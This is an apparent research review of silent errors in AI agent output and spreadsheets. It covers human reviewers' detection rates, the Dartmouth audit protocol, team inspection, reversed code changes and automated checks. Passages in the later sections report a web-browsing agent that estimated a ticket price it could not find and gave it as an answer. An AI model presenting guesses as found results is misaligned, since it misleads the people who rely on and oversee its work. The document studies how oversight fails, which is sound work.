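If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for the data of Kwa and colleagues, who measure a task's length by how long a person would need for it. An agent's half-life $h$ is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

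$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, or roughly a third of its half-life.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was between a sixth and a quarter of the length at which they succeeded half the time. For the agent with a half-life of one hour, that would be 10 to 15 minutes instead of the 19 that the half-life model predicts. Success therefore falls faster than predicted among short tasks and more slowly among long ones.

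Zhao proves that such data cannot show that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk in each task stays constant or rises, just as a mixture of documents can in DELEGATE-52. Researchers have read the curve as a sign of falling risk, and Ord reached that conclusion in 2026.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao used them to reanalyze the data and found no sign that the risk falls as a task proceeds. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the results suggested that it rises. That conclusion holds only if the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was not true of the arithmetic chains.

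These data cover both silent and explicit failures, and record only whether the agent completed the task. Zhao recommends that benchmarks that already repeat runs also record whether each run is still correct at fixed points. This would be especially useful for silent errors, because it would show at which step a run went wrong even when the agent continued without reporting a problem.

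## Why human reviewers miss errors

When researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet and ask someone to find them, that person finds about 60% on average. In recent experiments, people reviewing the work of AI tools caught between a third and about half of the errors.

### How many planted errors people find

The 60% is Panko's average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Results vary a good deal. Powell and colleagues mention one experiment in which people working alone found a third of the errors and another in which they found 67%.

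Some errors are much harder to find than others. Anderson gave experienced developers a spreadsheet with 14 planted errors. Three of the errors had detection rates below 10%, and half had rates below 40%. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

Experience with spreadsheets seems to help reviewers less than one might expect. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, participants found 56% of the errors on average. Panko reports that participants with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but found no more errors. Powell and colleagues write that expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success in the same experiment, which fits Panko's account only if success includes speed.

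In 1997, Galletta's group gave people a spreadsheet on paper or on screen, with or without its formulas. Participants found about 50% of the errors, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only numbers. This is surprising, because a SUM that leaves out a row is easiest to spot in the formula. Perhaps many participants judged whether the numbers looked right even when they could read the formulas.

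Most participants in these experiments had no training in inspecting spreadsheets, so trained inspectors might do better. But the participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, while someone who opens a colleague's budget to use it usually isn't looking for any.

Detection rates in other fields are also far from perfect.

| Task for one person | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, simple spelling errors | 81% |
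| Proofreading, more complex spelling errors | 66% |
| Inspecting a spreadsheet | 60% |
| Inspecting software | 20–40% or 40–60% |

Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, reports that proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of typing errors that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". Errors that form a word resemble silent errors in a spreadsheet because both look like something the writer could have meant.

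The table gives two ranges for software because Panko's papers give different ones. *Thinking is Bad* puts the detection rate at 40% to 60% and cites only Panko's own website, while the 2016 paper puts it at 20% to 40% and cites seven studies. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, cites the same seven studies for a rate of 40% or less. In one of them, people working alone found 23% of the planted errors. The lower range therefore has better support. If it is right, people find a larger share of errors in spreadsheets than in software, although the errors planted in spreadsheets may have been easier to find.

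### Why errors escape notice

In 2008 Powell and colleagues wrote that researchers still knew very little about why some errors escape detection. Panko offers several explanations, some supported by experiments and others interpretations that draw on general psychology.

A useful starting point is Panko's comparison of different types of error.

| Type of error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Slip or lapse (a mechanical error) | 85–99% |
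| Formula error (a logic error) | 40–60% |
| Modeling error (such as an omission or a misunderstood requirement) | About 0% |

Panko calls these numbers rough, and other experiments show smaller differences. Anderson's developers found less than 85% of even the simplest errors. When Teo and Tan's participants changed the assumptions in their own spreadsheets, they corrected 39% of their earlier mechanical errors and 30% of their logic errors and omissions. The order matches Panko's, but the gap is much narrower.

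People often don't recheck a value that looks plausible. Allwood observed students solving statistics problems and found that many of the errors they missed had aroused no suspicion. The students caught many others like them only because they sometimes paused to check recent work for no particular reason. However, they were checking their own work, and a second person might be more suspicious.

Panko explains the lack of suspicion with a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but about half of people immediately answer ten and feel as sure as they would of a correct answer. Applying this to spreadsheets is Panko's interpretation, which the detection experiments did not test.

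A reviewer also seldom has another figure to compare a result with because, as Panko points out, most spreadsheets calculate things that nobody had worked out before. People often ask a colleague to look over a spreadsheet and judge whether it seems reasonable. Panko knows of no evidence that this substantially reduces errors or that, as its supporters often say, it catches the most serious ones.

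**Omissions are hard to find because the missing item isn't there to check.** If a spreadsheet lists nine of a company's ten important costs, all nine rows may be correct, and a reviewer has to know from another source that there should be ten. Panko's detection rate of about zero for omissions is probably too low as a general figure, because Teo and Tan's participants corrected some of theirs. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

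**Finding errors in logic requires knowledge of the subject.** A reviewer who does not know how a loan accrues interest can read an incorrect interest formula carefully and not notice the error. Some experimental evidence supports this. In Galletta's 1993 experiment, certified accountants found slightly more errors than MBA students. Purser and Chadwick found that experienced users detected a much higher percentage of errors than novices. When they told participants which types of error to look for, participants found more risky practices but fewer wrong values, so such a list can apparently draw attention away from other errors.

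Even a reviewer who spots a doubtful formula may let it pass, as the Dartmouth auditors sometimes did. Panko and Halverson use the term "Cassandra errors" for mistakes that are hard to prove even after someone has noticed them.

**Reviewers never learn about the errors they miss.** Someone who finds six of the ten errors in a spreadsheet knows only about those six, so the inspection seems to have gone well. Panko argues that this is why people overestimate their ability to find errors.

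Panko reports that every study of this question has found overconfidence. In one unpublished study, developers said they did not see how their spreadsheets could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing them. But when the researchers asked whether testing took 20% to 40% of their time, as it often does in software companies, a typical reply was that this would be crazy. The explanation for this overconfidence is less certain. These studies did not test whether people become more realistic once they learn what they missed.

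Industry records of software inspections show that people find fewer errors when they read too fast or for too long. Panko recommends reading for about an hour at a time, at 100 lines of code per hour. *Thinking is Bad* gives limits of two hours and 200 lines, so the exact numbers are evidently uncertain. Nobody has established equivalent limits for spreadsheets.

If a formula takes as long to check as a line of code, checking all 1,294 formulas in the median workbook from the Dartmouth audit would take 13 hours at the slower rate. Checking only the unique formulas would take one or two hours, so the reviewer's workload depends heavily on whether they can safely skip copied formulas.

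AI agents make reviewers' shortage of time worse. GPT-5.4 built each of its FrontierFinance models in about an hour, and inspecting one carefully could easily take longer.

### People reviewing the work of a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find silent errors in an agent's work. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a planted error. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

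Participants found and fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different choice of errors could have given a very different average.

Most participants tried to check the code, and the researchers traced how far each one got. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Participants could reveal the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should bring the balance to zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

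| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors, as one would expect if reviewers need to know the subject. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results, much as spreadsheet experience did not help Galletta's participants find more errors.

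Participants who missed an error were usually confident in the solution, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed error (79%). Time spent on a task was a better guide than confidence to whether they had dealt with the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

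The experiment also partly tests Panko's explanation for overconfidence. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had fared, feedback that reviewers usually lack. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they chose more relevant tests and interpreted the results better. But their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Learning about missed errors seems to have improved their checking without making them less confident. Some of the improvement may also come from practice or from the artificial setting, since one participant began to suspect a trap in the questions.

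A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent error came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is weak. If the effect is real, a reliable agent will be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its reviewers will see long runs of correct work between errors.

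### Other kinds of AI output

In the coding experiment, people had to complete a task as well as check the agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants only checked an agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They recognized about 52% of the wrong answers, which were the agent's own errors.

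People recognized 39% of wrong answers when the screen showed a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it showed an explanation with citations, and 65% when it showed a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

Users who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can visit the right website and still read the wrong price. In an earlier test, the same agent could not find a child's ticket price for an aquarium in six attempts and estimated it instead. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

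The researchers then combined the best features of these displays into a new one and tested it on another 12 people. These participants found errors faster, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who had used the original display.

Physicians did worse in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues on AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. An epocrates summary adds that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors.

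| What people reviewed | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, average of nine experiments | 60% |
| Answers from a web-browsing agent | 52% |
| Code from an agent | 39%, found and fixed |
| Drafts of messages to patients | About 33% |

These rates don't show that AI errors are harder to find than human ones, because the tasks differed and the programmers and physicians had other work besides looking for errors. Their situation is probably closer to ordinary office work than a task devoted only to inspecting a spreadsheet is.

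A wrong suggestion can also lead experts to an answer they would otherwise have avoided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's advice automation bias. The review suggests that fluent, confident text could strengthen this bias, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

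In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. When nobody knows it, experts may not agree on what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged summaries of 40 data analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers for each. Their agreement on whether an analysis contained a major methodological error was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Adding a reviewer to such work may therefore change which errors people report without showing which reports are correct.

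Reports of real incidents also suggest that errors most often go unnoticed in finished work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 152 incidents in which users failed to catch an error. In 114 of them (75%), the error was in a delivered output that looked correct. In the other 38, the agent carried the error into later actions. The collection can include only errors that someone eventually discovered.

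### Whether reversed changes reveal silent errors

Companies can't plant errors in all their work, so they often rely on signs of trouble afterwards. In software, one sign is the share of code changes that someone later reverses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes per month as in early 2025. The share of changes that were reversals stayed flat or fell slightly.

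Over the same period, the number of changes tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in the review of code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For other changes the figure was 46%, so attention to human-written code also fell.

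If thinner review had let many more errors through, one might expect more reversals. But a developer reverses a change only after someone has noticed a problem with it:

$$\text{share reversed} = \text{share with an error} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share of those reversed}$$

Suppose that 4% of changes contain an error, people notice half of these errors, and they reverse the change in half of the cases they notice. Then 1% of changes are reversed. If the share with an error doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the errors, the share reversed is still 1%, but the share with an unnoticed error has tripled from 2% to 6%.

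Someone usually notices when a change causes a crash, so the steady rate of reversals is reasonable evidence that explicit failures did not surge. It is much weaker evidence about silent errors. He et al. caution that some defects never lead to a reversal and that a growing volume of changes dilutes the share of reversals. They interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

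Their data on bug fixes don't settle the question. They estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. This could mean that AI-written code contained more errors, or that developers used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which favors the second explanation. But a silent error may go unnoticed for much longer than two weeks, and the researchers had no records linking each fix to the change that caused the problem.

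## Which inspection methods found the errors in spreadsheets

In the Dartmouth audit of 50 workbooks, auditors found 82% of the errors using software and the rest by reading the remaining formulas. In a later experiment on errors that students had made, one of those programs was almost useless. Software mainly exposes errors that leave a visible trace, and many errors leave none. Inspection by several people has the highest measured detection rate, about 80%.

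### The Dartmouth protocol

Powell and colleagues designed the protocol so that people with moderate Excel experience could audit any finished spreadsheet without help from its developer. They tried it on more than 100 spreadsheets and revised it many times. Training a new auditor took about ten hours.

The protocol has eleven steps. In steps 1 to 4, the auditor runs two commercial programs, XL Analyst and Spreadsheet Professional, copies the results into a record sheet, writes down what each worksheet is for and lists the Excel functions it uses. The auditor searches for errors in steps 5 to 9, then rates the workbook's design and records the time spent in the last two steps.

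| Step | Method | Error instances found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reviewing XL Analyst's report on 17 risky conditions | 14 | 3% |
| 6 | Studying a map of each worksheet's formulas | 214 | 44% |
| 7 | Reviewing Spreadsheet Professional's 25 automated tests | 169 | 35% |
| 8 | Reading all formulas not yet reviewed | 86 | 18% |
| 9 | Changing the inputs | None recorded | 0% |

These counts are sums over the six types of error. The published totals differ from them by up to three.

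XL Analyst came first but revealed very little. When a workbook meets one of XL Analyst's conditions, the program gives the address of only one cell, even if dozens have the same problem.

### How a map exposes an error

Spreadsheet Professional draws a map of each worksheet, with a code in place of each cell's contents. The Tuck School of Business's *Auditing Protocol 8.1* (2006), the full instructions for the auditors, explains that an F marks a new formula and a "<" marks a formula copied from the cell to its left.

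Suppose a row adds up a company's costs for each month of the year. If the developer wrote the January formula and copied it across, the map of that row is

`F<<<<<<<<<<<`

If someone later changed the July formula so that it leaves out one cost, the map becomes

`F<<<<<FF<<<<`

July and August each have an F because their formulas differ from the previous month's. The auditor then opens the July cell to check whether the change had a good reason. On the worksheet itself, the July total looks like all the others.

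Powell and colleagues found maps quick to use and rarely misleading. But a map shows only where a formula changes. If the January formula is wrong and the other eleven months repeat it, all twelve totals are wrong and the row still looks regular on the map.

The auditors used maps to find 59 of the 106 logic errors but only 40 of the 159 reference errors. The automated tests exposed 83 of the reference errors, partly because one test looks for formulas that refer to blank cells.

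Maps also exposed eight of the 13 omissions, which is surprising because reviewers usually miss this type of error. This is probably because the instructions define an omission as a formula made wrong by a blank input cell. A blank cell is visible on a map, unlike a cost that the developer never thought of.

### The order of the steps

Powell and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the steps influenced these shares. The auditors had found four fifths of the errors before they read the remaining formulas. If they had started by reading, they would have found many of the same errors that way.

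The automated tests show the effect of the order most clearly. They flagged 1,757 of the 4,855 error cells, but the auditors credited the tests with only 1,082, presumably because they had already found most of the others on the maps. The shares therefore depend on this particular sequence and don't show how many errors each method would find on its own.

### False warnings

The automated tests missed 64% of the error cells, and 90% of their warnings were false. They produced 62,719 warnings, or about 1,250 per workbook. Checking every warning in one workbook at ten seconds each would take about three and a half hours, longer than the average audit. Auditors were instructed to spot-check the warnings, which is reasonable when many of them concern copies of the same formula.

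The warnings were still better than chance. About 10% of them pointed to an error cell, while only 1.8% of all formulas were errors. The real advantage may be smaller, because the software gave an average of 3.6 warnings for each error cell it caught.

Some tests appear to be far more precise. Of 316 warnings about references to blank cells, 285 (90%) concerned a reference error. Powell and colleagues also report that cells flagged by any of five other tests had an 80% to 90% chance of being a hard-coding error, meaning a number typed into a formula. But one of these tests looks for forward references, which have no obvious connection with hard-coding. It is also hard to see how 90% of all warnings could be false if so many tests were this precise. The percentages for individual tests may count only the warnings about cells that the auditors had classified as errors.

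False warnings can do harm if people act on them. Panko cites an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students who didn't, because they often accepted its incorrect suggestions. The same could happen with spreadsheet software, but Panko notes that this needs testing.

### Time

An audit took 3.25 hours on average, or about 20 minutes per error instance, and ranged from 0.8 to 15.3 hours. These times include recording and classifying the errors. Powell and colleagues conclude that an effective audit takes five to ten hours, longer than their own auditors usually took.

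In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Salvatore Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the auditors worked too fast to find everything. They point out that software inspectors miss more errors when they read fast.

This criticism is stronger for large workbooks than for typical ones. At the 100 formulas an hour assumed earlier, checking the median workbook's unique formulas would take one or two hours, no longer than the average audit. Checking the workbook with the most unique formulas (1,685 or 4,081, depending on the program) would take 17 or 41 hours, but the longest audit took 15.3. Auditors had instructions to examine every formula "at least quickly", and they can hardly have done more than that in the largest workbooks.

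### Changing the inputs

Common advice is to enter unusual values and see whether the results make sense. Powell and colleagues expected this to work well and at first planned to do it early in each audit, but it was often ineffective or impossible because the auditors could not tell which numbers were inputs and which were outputs. The published counts show no errors found by this step, though it came last, when there were fewer errors left to find.

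According to Panko, a more basic difficulty is that there is usually no correct result to compare the spreadsheet's output with, which software testers call the oracle problem. There are also too many combinations of inputs to try, since ten inputs with three possible values each allow 59,049. People also tend to choose values that are likely to confirm that their work is correct.

Panko considers the method more suitable for checking a spreadsheet after a change. The tester enters the old inputs again and looks for differences in results that should have stayed the same. This can reveal new errors, but not errors that were already there.

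### Inspection by teams

Software companies inspect code in teams because one person misses many errors. The best-known method comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) presented inspections as a way to measure and control programmers' work.

In Fagan's method, a moderator runs the inspection. The inspectors first attend a meeting that introduces the program, then study it alone. At a second meeting, one of them explains the code in their own words while the group looks for errors and another member writes them down. The developer takes part too. The group leaves corrections until after the meeting, and someone later checks that they were made properly. Fagan intended the time alone only for understanding the program, but in many later versions the inspectors also look for errors at that stage.

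Hicks used this approach at the telephone company NYNEX to inspect the capital budgeting spreadsheet mentioned earlier. Three people with access to the developer inspected each of its six main modules. They studied one formula in detail, then checked that its neighbors were consistent with it. Most of the 45 errors they found were logic errors, which people working alone often miss. The inspection's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many errors the spreadsheet contained.

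In 2000 Panko estimated from studies of software that group inspection finds about 80% of errors. His later papers give 60% to 80% for each round of inspection. Some experiments found lower rates. In one, individuals found 23% of the errors planted in a program, the average team of three found 44%, and the best team found 63%.

The main evidence for spreadsheets is an experiment in Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999). Sixty students looked for eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups.

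The groups found no new errors when they met. They only combined the errors their members had already found, so the improvement came from having three lists of errors instead of one. One group left out an error that a member had found alone.

Three separate lists should have done even better if each person's chance of finding an error were independent of the others'. All three inspectors would then miss an error only 5% of the time:

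$$1-(1-0.63)^3 \approx 0.95$$

The groups fell short of 95% because inspectors tend to miss the same errors. For example, suppose half of the errors are easy, and each person has a 95% chance of finding any one of them, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 31%. One person would find 63% of all the errors on average. Three people would find nearly all of the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones, or 84% overall, which is close to the actual result. Panko found that groups helped most with the errors that individuals missed most often.

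If a group only combines its members' lists of errors, the meeting may not be worth holding. Several studies of software inspection reached that conclusion, according to a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. The column cites a 1997 review which found that meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks. A company could have three people inspect a spreadsheet separately and merge their lists, though they might still need to discuss whether each suspected error is real.

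Larger teams may find more errors. In one company's inspection records, teams of three found errors in 1.8% of lines and teams of four in 2.8%. But the teams presumably inspected different code, and the larger teams' code may have contained more errors.

### Building in groups

People can also work together while they build a spreadsheet. In the experiment mentioned earlier, individuals got 4.6% of cells wrong, compared with only 1.0% for groups of three. The share of spreadsheets with at least one error was 86% for individuals and 27% for groups. The groups' cell error rate was nearly 80% lower, which is about the same as the share of errors that groups of three found by inspection.

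Other experiments were less encouraging. In one, pairs got fewer cells wrong than individuals, but 78% of the pairs' spreadsheets contained an error, compared with 79% of the individuals'. Groups of four still had errors in 64% of their spreadsheets. In Janvrin and Morrison's experiment, pairs got 8% of the links between worksheets wrong, while individuals got 7% to 10% wrong.

A group of three also uses three people's time. These experiments did not compare three people building a spreadsheet together against one building it and two inspecting it.

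### Rebuilding the model

Building the same model twice and comparing the results can reveal errors. Lukasic found the errors in the two spreadsheets mentioned earlier this way. When the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, and the tester can trace the calculation back to where they diverge.

Rebuilding can expose errors that a map cannot, such as a wrong formula copied across a whole row. It can also reveal a forgotten cost if the second builder works from the original requirements, not the first spreadsheet. But if both builders misunderstand an instruction in the same way, their results will agree and both will be wrong. In the Wall Task, people tended to forget the same few things, so two builders could easily make the same mistake.

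Two spreadsheets are too few to show how well the method works in general, and there is no count of the errors that Lukasic's versions missed. The method also requires doing most of the work again.

Double data entry applies the same idea with less work. Someone types every input twice into separate areas, and the spreadsheet highlights any differences. Panko recommends it because a person is unlikely to make the same typing mistake twice. However, only six of the 483 error instances in the Dartmouth audit were input errors, though the auditors had few ways to check the inputs.

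### Choosing what to inspect

The British tax authority receives far more spreadsheets than it can inspect. *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (Butler, 2008) describes how the authority's auditors decide which ones are worth inspecting.

An auditor first asks how much money is at risk, then how likely errors are. Warning signs include a developer who doesn't understand the tax rules, a missing specification and no record of testing. The auditor can stop at this point without opening the file. If the risk justifies more work, the auditor measures the spreadsheet's size and complexity and decides again whether to continue. According to *Spreadsheet Risk* (2007), an account from the tax authority, specialists examine in depth only a small proportion of the thousands of spreadsheets.

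For those, the auditor uses SpACE, a program the authority developed. It traces the chain of cells from the inputs to the final result so that the auditor can check the key formulas. The auditor then checks the copied formulas and 14 types of high-risk cell. One type is a number stored as text, which looks normal, but a SUM formula ignores it. Panko notes that someone could cheat on taxes by turning a number into text and aligning it to the right so that it still looks like a number.

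The Dartmouth group also planned to follow the chain of cells, but gave up because many workbooks had hundreds of outputs and no single chain. The method suits tax calculations, which usually lead to one amount.

Panko objects to inspecting only the riskiest formulas because, although complex formulas are more likely to be wrong, ordinary ones are far more numerous. If a workbook has 20 risky formulas with a 10% error rate and 400 ordinary ones with a 2% error rate, the risky formulas will contain two errors on average and the ordinary ones eight. An auditor who reads only the risky ones will therefore miss at least 80% of the errors. Panko accepts that this trade-off is reasonable for a tax authority, which wants to recover as much tax as it can for each hour of work.

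### Commercial audits

In the City of London, large financial transactions usually depend on a spreadsheet that outside specialists have audited. *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (Croll, 2007) describes a typical audit. The spreadsheet often arrives a few days before the deal is due to close and contains 1,000 to 10,000 unique formulas or more. Accountants or trainee accountants inspect it cell by cell using software. They may tick off every cell on a printed map to prove they examined it.

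The auditors then check the spreadsheet as a whole, for example whether the balance sheet balances and the loan terms match the legal documents. Any change at this stage means inspecting the affected formulas again. Finally, they vary inputs such as interest rates and costs, and sometimes still find errors.

This work takes from 25 to several hundred hours. Aurigemma and Panko give similar figures. In one author's commercial experience, teams of three to five averaged about 50 hours per person. The Dartmouth auditors spent a small fraction of that time, but most of their workbooks were much smaller.

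Auditing firms accept financial liability for significant errors they miss, so they have a strong reason to be thorough. But nobody has published their detection rate. *EuSpRIG 2006 Commercial Spreadsheet Review* (2008) describes a lighter commercial review that gives a consultant enough understanding to quote a fixed price for changes, while "falling far short" of proving the spreadsheet correct.

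### Whether software can replace reading

Powell and colleagues believe that auditing software is "far more effective" than reading without it. They did not test this directly, because all their auditors used software. The auditors still had to notice a break in the software's map and decide whether it was an error.

*Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (Nixon and O'Hara, 2010) tested five tools on a sales report with 17 planted errors. A tool received three points for making an error obvious, two for strongly hinting at it, one for a vague indication and none for missing it. SpACE scored 84% of the possible points, Spreadsheet Detective 80%, Operis Analysis Kit 65%, Excel's own functions 47% and Excel Auditor 27%.

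These scores include credit for vague indications, so they are not detection rates. Excel Auditor earned most of its points this way and did not make any error obvious. Nixon also knew where the errors were, which makes hints easier to follow. The exception was SpACE, which Butler operated without knowing the locations, so its high score is more convincing. But Butler was an expert user, and four of the 17 errors were the same easily visible mistake, a formula overwritten with a number.

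Omissions had the lowest average score of the error types tested, at 0.8 out of three points. Three of the five tools missed both omissions. SpACE and Operis Analysis Kit made it obvious that a row was missing from a single worksheet, but only SpACE gave any useful hint when Nixon and O'Hara removed a row from every worksheet.

Anderson compared 65 people and 11 software tools on the same planted errors. The people found 37% of the errors on average and the tools found 27%, but the people and tools had very different strengths.

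| Planted error | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| SUM includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |

Aurigemma and Panko used natural errors in their own experiment. Students had prepared projected income statements from a written description, and 44 of these spreadsheets contained 97 errors. One group of students looked for the errors without software and found 54 of them (56%). Five other students ran Excel's error checker and Spreadsheet Professional, the program that had worked well at Dartmouth. They already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether a warning would have helped an inspector.

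Aurigemma and Panko counted five useful warnings in 970 opportunities (97 errors, two programs and five students), a detection rate of 0.52%. This understates the software's performance, because all five students judged the same two programs. If we count each error once, the programs usefully flagged at most five of the 97, or about 5%, still far below the 56% that people found.

### Why the verdicts differ

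Planted errors, such as a number typed over a formula, tend to be easy to define and insert, and they often leave the kind of trace that software looks for. In the students' spreadsheets, 84% of the errors were planning errors, in which the developer had the wrong idea before typing anything. Someone who believes that income is revenue plus expenses will write a neat, consistent formula that gives the wrong result.

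Whether errors are planted or natural seems to matter much less for people than for software. People found 56% of the natural errors and an average of 60% of the planted ones. A test with planted errors may therefore give a fair idea of how well people inspect spreadsheets but greatly overstate what software can do.

The Dartmouth errors occurred naturally too, so planting cannot explain why software did so well there. Hard-coding doesn't explain it either, because maps and software tests still account for 80% of the errors that remain after excluding the 182 hard-coding errors.

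A more likely reason is that an audit counts only the errors that someone finds. If the Dartmouth auditors missed as many errors as they found, software helped expose 82% of the errors found but only 41% of all the errors. The auditors would be especially likely to miss planning errors, since they could not ask the developers what a spreadsheet was supposed to do.

The experiment was also not a full test of the software, because Aurigemma and Panko did not test maps, which exposed more errors at Dartmouth than the automated tests did. Maps might not have helped much, though. The income statements covered only two years, so there was little copying and few patterns for an error to break.

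Newer software automates the search for broken patterns. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2019) looks for formulas that don't fit the rectangular blocks of similar formulas around them. On a set of 70 spreadsheets, it took a median of five seconds each and did significantly better than the best earlier program. At that speed, a company could check every spreadsheet it has. But like a map, the program relies on breaks in a pattern, so it would probably miss a formula that is wrong throughout a block.

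Aurigemma and Panko propose running such software on working spreadsheets and having teams inspect the same files thoroughly. If several inspectors worked separately, their results could also be used to estimate how many errors everyone missed.

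## Which checks find silent errors in agent work

The most effective check in recent experiments required certain numbers from a data service to add up. It cut wrong answers from 74% to 2% of faulty runs, but only when the harness enforced it, and mostly because the agent then gave no answer. Other checks are less dependable. Tests miss errors that nobody anticipated, model judges have found from a fifth to nine tenths of errors, and a majority vote fails when models make the same mistake.

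### Tests

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. It can reveal errors only in what the author thought to check.

*When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its user. The system had 4,286 unit tests, each for a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare its setup and behavior with written rules. In eight weeks, 22 silent failures got past all of these tests and checks and lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the output as an ordinary user would and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that an analysis had not arrived.

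The study includes only failures that the tests missed, so these figures are not a detection rate. An audit of 15 of the incidents found that the governance checks in place before each incident could not have prevented any of them, although they could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks the operator added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

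Some tests contained the same wrong assumption as the code. One function searched three locations for a file, but on the live system the file was in none of them. The tests passed because they put the file where the function searched, and the live system ran without a filter for five days.

Other checks never ran. The program that ran the 827 governance checks looked for their code under the wrong label, found none for 67 of them, and recorded those as passes. This went unnoticed for months, until the operator deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check passed. The spreadsheet experiments used the same method, seeding errors to test inspectors.

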